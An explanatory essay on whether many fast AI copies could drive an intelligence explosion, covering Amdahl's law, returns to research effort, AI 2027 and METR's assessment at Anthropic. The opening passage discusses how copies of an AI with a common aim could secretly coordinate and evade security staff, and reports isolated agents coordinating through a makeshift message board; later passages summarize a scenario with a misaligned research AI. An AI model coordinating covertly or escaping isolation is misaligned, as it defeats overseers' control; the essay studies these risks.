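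Even copies with a common aim would have to find and trust one another. Karnofsky suggests they could open email accounts and write to each other. But the company's security staff could read those emails, or pretend to be a copy and ask about the plan. A method that lets one copy check whether another is trustworthy might also help people check. Coordination on a small scale has already happened, though. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board.

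Paying customers also limit how many chips a developer can use for its own work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, Uko (2026) reports that both companies are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while builders finish much larger ones. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them was growing only 3.4-fold. A developer that wanted to run a million copies for its own research might therefore have to turn customers away.

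This competition limits how many copies work on any one project, but not the total, because a copy that answers a customer's emails is still a copy of the same system. Karnofsky expects that people would create most of the copies themselves, because it would be profitable, and would give them access to companies' decisions and perhaps to robots and weapons. High demand makes this part of his argument more plausible.

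## Can many copies do the work of one faster mind?

With a thousand copies of a system, a company can do a thousand times as much work in a day, but it may not finish a particular job a thousand times sooner. The speed-up depends on how much of the job consists of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. A law firm preparing for a trial can hand ten thousand documents to ten thousand copies and get through them all in minutes. But however many copies it has, it can't write the appeal until it knows the verdict.

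A faster copy reads the documents sooner and drafts the appeal sooner once the verdict arrives. Serial speed therefore helps with more kinds of work than extra copies do, although neither makes the judge decide faster.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies his formula to AI agents:

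S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here N is the number of agents, p is the share of the job they can divide among themselves, and S is how many times faster they finish. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go on steps that must be done in order.

| Copies | Hours at ordinary speed | Speed-up | Hours if each copy runs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
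| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 | 1.01 |

Adding copies can never make this job more than ten times faster. A single copy running at ten times the speed finishes in ten hours, slightly sooner than a million ordinary copies would. The last column shows that the gains from speed and from copying multiply, so a company with both has a much larger advantage than a company with only one.

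Copies can sometimes avoid waiting for a sequential step by preparing for every outcome in advance. The law firm could draft two appeals before the verdict, one for each outcome, and throw one away. But the number of drafts doubles with each yes-or-no step, so covering every outcome of ten steps in a row takes 1,024 drafts, and twenty steps take about a million. A thousandfold increase in copies therefore covers only about ten extra steps, unless the copies can guess which outcomes are likely.

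Amdahl's formula also leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this time and gives the example of a code review in which agents can divide 80% of the work but lose 20% of their effort to coordination. Going from two agents to four raises the speed-up from 1.43 to 2.22. Going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 3.08 to 3.81, and the ceiling is 5. The example keeps the loss at 20% for every team size, which understates the loss for large teams.

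### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Economists usually model the rate of research progress as proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour and λ (lambda) is a fixed exponent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, for example because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

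By contrast, a whole team that works a thousand times faster does a year's research in about nine hours, whatever the value of λ, provided it never has to wait for anything outside the team.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress with a thousand times as many researchers | 32 times | 251 times |
| Progress with one team running a thousand times faster | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Increase in researchers needed to match the faster team | 1,000,000 times | 5,600 times |

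Under Amdahl's law, no number of ordinary copies could match a single copy that is fast enough. With a constant λ, enough ordinary copies always can, although the number needed may be absurdly large. The two models agree fairly well for small teams but differ enormously for the very large teams that AI makes possible.

### A ceiling that moves

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that economists are wrong to leave out the ceiling. Trammell gives the example of engineers at a robot factory trying to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

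Better tools can raise the ceiling. With an accurate simulator of the production line, the engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and counts Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents among them. In his model, useful research effort equals the available labour and equipment, up to the amount that this technology can put to use at once. He thinks the supply of labour and equipment has usually been the tighter limit. That could change if automation suddenly provides millions of researchers.

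The model has three cases, which matter for the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI:

1. The ability to use researchers in parallel grows at least as fast as the research effort available. The ceiling then makes no difference, and the standard economic models are right.
2. It grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than the available research effort. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
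3. It grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't know which case applies to AI research. He expects two bottlenecks. One is the time experiments take, since some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The other is coordination, since a million researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

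AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to make a large one-time jump but remain finite.

Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, a standard statistical formula implies that averaging the estimates of a thousand copies is no more accurate than averaging those of about five independent experts, and that adding more copies would barely help.

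A copy that tries a different experiment can still find something new, because research isn't only averaging. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure how many members of a team contribute independent evidence, using a small trial to estimate an exponent, β. Extra agents still add something if β is positive, but the team has a hard ceiling if β is about zero. The developer can then test whether a mixture of different models raises β. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

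### Experiments with teams of agents

To measure the ceiling, Trammell suggests giving the same research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to ever larger groups of agents for a fixed time. His accompanying paper also suggests looking back at past improvements to that model. If the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them all at the same time, but if each depends on the last, researchers probably had to find them in order.

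Researchers have already run smaller experiments on team size. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. All the agents used the same weights, shared files, wrote to one another on a message board and received a common reward. The paper compared the team with one agent that had to write as many tokens as the whole team, and with eight agents that worked separately before another copy chose the best of their answers.

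All three arrangements reached similar average scores, but the team worked about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. On hard mathematical proofs, for example, the team took 48 minutes and the single agent took 132. The researchers calculated these times from activity logs, assuming that every agent wrote 50 tokens a second.

Up to nine agents thus did the work of one agent running about three times faster. That fits λ = 0.5, since the square root of nine is three, but it also fits Amdahl's law if a quarter of the work is sequential. An experiment with nine agents can't distinguish between these two models, yet for ten thousand agents, λ = 0.5 predicts a hundredfold speed-up, while Amdahl's law predicts slightly less than fourfold.

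The results also depended on the task. On JobBench, a test of professional work, the score rose steadily from 21.4% for one agent to 37.0% for a team with eight specialists. On the proofs, four specialists did better than eight. On a difficult set of software problems, two specialists raised the score from 27.5% to 35.3%, but eight lowered it to 23.5%.

Training also mattered. Two other models, which had not practised working this way, did worse as teams of eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar software. But the model that had practised improved on 12 of the 16, which supports Trammell's view that developers can raise the limit.

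*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports larger gains for a small model with 9 billion weights. Sixteen agents scored 65.3% on a test of finding obscure facts, compared with 38.1% for one. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix real software bugs, scores levelled off after eight agents. They levelled off at the same point when the agents worked separately, so the limit was probably the model's ability rather than poor coordination.

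Larger teams can even perform worse than smaller ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rises to a peak and then falls as the team grows, while token use rises with the square of the team's size. Eight copies of Llama 3.1 did much worse on logic problems than one copy, because they passed faulty or irrelevant reasoning to one another. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so newer models may handle this better. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found early gains followed by rising coordination overhead, and recommends limiting which agents communicate with each other.

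For agents that do AI research, *AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for the trade-off between numbers and time:

score = 100g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

Here t is the running time, N is the number of agents, and α, β and γ are constants. Extra time has diminishing returns in this formula too, so a faster team might not keep its full advantage. But the formula can't be used to test whether enough agents could replace time, because it assumes they can. It was chosen partly because the score approaches 100 as N grows without limit.

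### Does new insight need a faster mind?

Liang thinks that extra copies are useful for routine work but not for new ideas. The model behind this claim starts with a person who directs AI agents. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν (nu) of them are novel, meaning that the agents can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work. If each of these costs a fixed amount per decision, human effort is:

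H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

The other three constants stand for checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents make the constants smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort.

Liang then applies the idea to research that AI systems do themselves. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the last, so adding agents doesn't help, but a system that thinks a hundred times faster can get through a year of successive insights in a few days. If 10% of scientific work is insight and the rest is routine, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from copies to ten times. Liang says this explains Amodei's forecast of a century of biological progress in five to ten years. It explains only the ten-year end of that range, since five years would require insight to be 5% of the work.

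The main weakness is that the model never derives the claim about insight. The idea that breakthroughs have to come one after another is a separate assumption about science. The model itself assumes that decisions are roughly independent, and a company can share independent decisions among many copies. In Liang's own calculation for human teams, which divides decisions this way, a task that would take one person about 5,000 units of time takes a hundred people 100 units, including time spent on coordination.

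Other assumptions may fail as AI improves. The model assumes that agents can't learn during a task, which Liang considers the assumption most likely to fail. It also assumes that people must inspect the output, which isn't true when a computer can check it. The model further assumes that agents carry out a person's intentions. Liang excludes agents with their own goals, so the limit on human effort is no reassurance about misaligned systems.

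A test came from mathematics six months after Liang's paper. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

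Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about a century of agent time. But no chain of reasoning could be longer than what one agent can write in 88 hours, even if the agents passed it from one to another. At GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, that is about 17 million tokens, less than a seven-thousandth of the total. A single copy in Ultrafast mode could write that much in just over six hours, but to finish the work in that time it would have to choose the right step every time. Most of the work was probably searching for the right steps, which many copies can do in parallel.

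This is strong evidence against the claim that more agents don't help with new insight, at least where a computer can check the answer. Liang allows for such an exception in mathematics. The evidence is weaker on how many agents the problem needed, because OpenAI didn't try the problem again with fewer. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours, and the larger effort started from their result.

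People also did some of the coordination. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents off less promising problems, and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

### Slow companies and fast ones

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, start from the opposite direction. They ask how much an AI company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer, and use the answer to judge how much it would gain from faster and more numerous ones. They compare three imaginary companies:

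| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading companies after rapid hiring | Similar to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

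AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. As working time increases, the number of chips falls to keep total computing the same.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. If the step up to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, automation would make progress at least ten times faster, and his best guess is twenty times. Anyone who expects a much smaller effect has to explain why speeding researchers up would help so much less than slowing them down would hurt.

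The comparison already includes a penalty for large teams. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many. The essay treats these two differences as equal steps, which amounts to using λ = 0.7 for the smaller teams and λ = 0.3 for the larger ones. AutomatedCorp's extra staff then multiply useful labour by about three and its speed multiplies it by 50, for a total of about 160. An estimate of twenty therefore implies that fixed computing power cancels most of the gain. The essay also assumes that the AI researchers are varied enough to find the best ideas, which Trammell doubts is true of current models.

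Commenters questioned whether the two steps are comparable. SlowCorp couldn't complete a normal training run in a week. Today's methods also suit companies that have months to work and far fewer chips per person. A company that had always faced SlowCorp's limits would have automated more of its experiments and would waste less of its computing. The essay asks readers to ignore the difficulty of splitting up training runs, but it is hard for them to know whether their intuitions are still influenced by it.

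Another reader expected a thousand research groups to produce the same 20 insights 50 times, and lowered the estimated speed-up from twentyfold to tenfold. The reply was that a larger staff is only part of AutomatedCorp's advantage. Even at λ = 0.4, fifty times as many staff provide about five times as much labour, and they still think fifty times faster.

A third objection is that ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, so companies test them at close to full size and can run only a few such tests. This matters more than the objection about duplicated insights because it limits fast researchers as well as numerous ones. A company could respond by aiming for a smaller model and running many experiments near that size. It would give up some of the benefit of its chips, but faster research might more than make up for the loss. Nobody in the discussion had measurements that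 could settle the point.

### 330,000 copies for a month

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and others published in 2025, shows how much depends on the penalty for parallel work. By October 2027 in the scenario, a company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking at 57 times human speed. Together they do about 1.6 million person-years of thinking in that month (330,000 × 57 / 12).

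If copies were perfect substitutes for time, this would be equivalent to a team of 100 people working for nearly 16,000 years. But the company has 3,300 times as many researchers as that team, and the equivalent falls sharply if the extra ones are worth less:

| Value of extra researchers | Equivalent time for a team of 100 people |
|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 1) | 15,700 years |
| λ = 0.8 | 3,100 years |
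| λ = 0.5 | 270 years |
| λ = 0.3 | 54 years |
| Only 100 researchers can work usefully at once | 5 years |

For the same number of copies at the same speed, the figures in the table differ by a factor of 3,300. An error in the speed changes every figure proportionally, so halving the speed halves them all. Halving the number of copies lowers the figure for λ = 0.5 by less than a third and doesn't change the last row.

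These figures apply only to thinking. The company still has only one month of computing for its experiments, and it has to split its chips between running the researchers and testing their ideas.

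## Could speed and copying cause a fast takeoff?

The 330,000 copies in *AI 2027* are doing AI research, so within a month they may find a way to run twice as many copies on the same chips, or to train a better successor.

### Round the loop

A company puts copies of its best system to work on AI research, and they find better software (algorithms, training data, code and research methods). The company uses that software to run more copies on the same chips, run each copy faster, or train a more capable system. It then puts the larger or improved workforce back on research, and none of these steps requires new chips.

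The workforce could grow very quickly this way. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed level of language model performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall. If software improvements alone kept up those rates, the same chips could run a hundred times as many copies in eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

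A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate, however. Engineers have long used better computers to design better chips, yet it has taken more and more researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate. Whether AI research speeds up depends on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues use a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

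dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is software quality, E is the amount of research labour, and λ is the exponent for researchers working in parallel. The new term, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team doubles software quality at regular intervals. If β is 1, each doubling takes the same team twice as long as the one before.

Suppose AI systems now do all the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many copies, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes:

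growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

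The formula fits best when better software means more copies. If it means more capable copies, the formula needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion, which they admit is questionable. This may undervalue more capable researchers, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. Ord calls the version with more copies a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, since a company could also put some of its effort into making the copies more capable.

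### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues set λ and β by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software is improving training efficiency.

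| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 |

After 17 months the software is about 500 times better, and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The whole sequence takes longer than a fast takeoff, which lasts days or months, but the last three doublings take only two months.

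The estimate of λ is the weakest. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Ord gives 1 as the maximum because researchers get in one another's way. The estimate may be high because the numbers of AI researchers and AI chips grew during the same years, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from extra computing, a bias that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Ho and Whitfill also count only people who published papers in a subfield, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields.

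With λ = 0.7 and the same β, r falls to 0.69 and progress slows. Each doubling takes 24% longer than the last, so nine doublings take more than nine years.

This rework may err in the other direction, because it changes λ but not β. When research labour and software both grow at steady rates, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data but learn very little about either one separately. Someone who trusts the ratio but doubts the value of λ should therefore lower both. With both lowered, progress still accelerates, but takes about 32 months to become ten times faster.

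| λ | β | r | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 11 times |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 111 months | one seventh |

The ratio r is very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include both acceleration and slowdown. Economists have also tested these formulas only on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Overall, the evidence slightly favours acceleration.

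An r below 1 wouldn't rule out a dangerous burst of progress. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate gain from replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers. Greenblatt's comparison of slow and fast companies suggested that full automation would make progress at least ten times faster. With that initial speed-up, even the slowing version in the last row of the table completes nine doublings in 11 months. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but the size of the initial jump may matter more for the first year.

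### Why growth doesn't run to infinity

If the table continued, each doubling would take less time than the last, and the total time would never pass 19 months. By then the formula gives infinite software quality.

Solomonoff found the same pattern in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

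2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The formula must stop working by the date at which it gives an infinite value, and researchers need to know what will stop it.

Ord's answer is the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once round the loop, from one system to its better successor. He compares it with a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. At 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length, which are too short to notice. In AI development a step may take months, and a formula that treats growth as continuous leaves these steps out.

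If every generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to develop, a company can complete only a finite number of generations before any given date. Each generation adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, however large the improvements become. Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up without limit.

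The proof implies that, in this model, shortening the trips matters more than gaining a lot from each one. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity, even if every trip multiplies capability by an astronomical number. If the nth trip instead takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, the times add up to about a hundred years, and growth reaches infinity by then even if the improvements keep shrinking.

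Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips takes decades.

He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to follow a different course. Progress would speed up while AI shortens the trips, grow exponentially at a fast but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off near some limit. The chips, the type of algorithm or the training data could impose that limit well before AI reaches any limit to intelligence itself.

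Progress could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made everything happen ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Training runs and experiments

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the last four doublings take just over three months in total. The company would have to make all four during a single training run, before the new model could help.

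If each generation of copies works for exactly three months before its successor takes over, and everything else stays as in the original calculation, nine doublings take about 27 months instead of 17. This delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, because growth keeps accelerating, although it never reaches infinity.

A company could also shorten the wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by finding more efficient ways to run it. If it makes training ten times as efficient, it can produce a model of the same ability in nine days instead of ninety. But a company in a race may prefer to train for the full ninety days and get a better model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these methods can go.

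Computing power for experiments may be a harder limit. Whitfill and Wu studied whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

Suppose testing an idea takes a run 1% the size of a full training run, and a company can run a hundred such tests a year. Its researchers then make training ten times as efficient. If the company uses the gain to train a model that is in effect ten times as large, each test also has to be ten times as large, so it can still run only a hundred a year. A million extra researchers would have to share those hundred tests.

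The limit disappears if small tests are informative enough. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI researchers may discover ways to make better predictions. But some ideas work only at large scale. The *transformer*, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains with plenty of computing power but only small gains with little, so a team that tested it only on small models might have abandoned it.

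Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own data by attempting problems and checking the answers. This method works fairly well for AI research, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. It works less well in biology, where checking an answer may require an experiment on living cells. An explosion could therefore produce systems far superhuman at programming but only moderately better than people at medicine.

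Tasks that AI can't do are another possible obstacle. If 5% of research still needed people working at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to twentyfold. The faster AI takes over the remaining tasks, the faster that limit rises. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

### Continuous but fast

None of these calculations includes a sudden leap in ability. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, has argued that continuous progress can still be fast. A car that accelerates smoothly to 200 kilometres an hour passes through every speed on the way, but may spend only a few seconds at each. In the same way, a company's AI might pass through every level between human and far superhuman ability within a year. People could learn from the intermediate systems, but would have little time to do so.

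The best-known description of such a year is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In this scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain automates programming in March 2027 and runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 system. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times faster, because programming was just one part of the work and computing power for experiments is limited. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and progress speeds up much further.

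Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned. The company finds evidence of this while hundreds of thousands of copies are doing its research, and has to decide whether to keep using them. In one ending, the company keeps using them because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down and builds a more transparent system, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

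The scenario was a best guess about one possible path. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but that it would probably come later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

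### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. Between August and October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

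METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

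Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) That explanation is much harder to defend once internal models are included. People outside the company, who see only the public models, could therefore easily miss an acceleration while it is happening.

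METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. The 80% guess implies that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. AI systems can't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

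Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

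Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord's example is chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The same progress looks steady when measured by ratings and explosive when measured by odds. An index of benchmark scores has no natural unit either, and models score close to the maximum on many of the tests in Anthropic's index.

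METR's *time horizon*, another popular measure, has a similar problem. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete. It has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues calculate that at this rate AI systems could do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. But Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, so a system could have one and still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

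### What the companies measure

According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, the company's AI systems wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. They completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. OpenAI reports that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

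Automating a large share of research doesn't necessarily speed it up much. If programming took up a fifth of a researcher's time, a system that did all of it instantly would make the researcher only 1.25 times as productive. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more striking because it includes work other than programming.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe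 from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Surveys of staff are less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

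### From twofold to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress requires researchers' own work to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence.

A model's ability depends on both chips and software. If the supply of chips is growing no faster than before, software must account for all of the faster progress, so it must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. After several months of faster progress, they have also used up more of the easy ideas. Cotra therefore puts the present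 speed-up at around tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report informally.

This is a gain in speed rather than in the number of researchers. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

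METR's doubts about such surveys weaken the support from the staff's own matching estimate. The result also depends heavily on the square root. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would require about 3.7 times as much labour, not 6.25 times.

Cotra's assumption of an exponent of one half also makes it harder for acceleration to continue, because it means that λ is 0.5 when computing stays fixed. After full automation, software progress would keep accelerating only if β were below 0.5, about half the value that Chan and colleagues use. But AI hasn't yet taken over all the work at Anthropic, so the speed-up could rise a long way before that condition matters.

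The *AI 2027* forecasters changed their minds quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. In November, five days after METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

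In July the same group had found that progress was slower than in the scenario. The two findings are compatible because the earlier one averaged many different predictions, while the later one concerns only how much AI speeds up research. But a large change in the forecast depends heavily on one assessment of one company, and the public can't see most of the evidence. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

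### The sceptics' case

In September, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that no such explosion is imminent. Naam is a futurist and novelist who predicted the rapid fall in the cost of solar power and batteries, so he doesn't generally expect technology to disappoint.

METR's later assessment is evidence that something unusual is happening, but much of it is compatible with Naam's conclusion. The acceleration is 1.4-fold when METR includes every developer, and people still direct the most important work. In September, Chan and colleagues also judged that AI was not yet contributing enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, although they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

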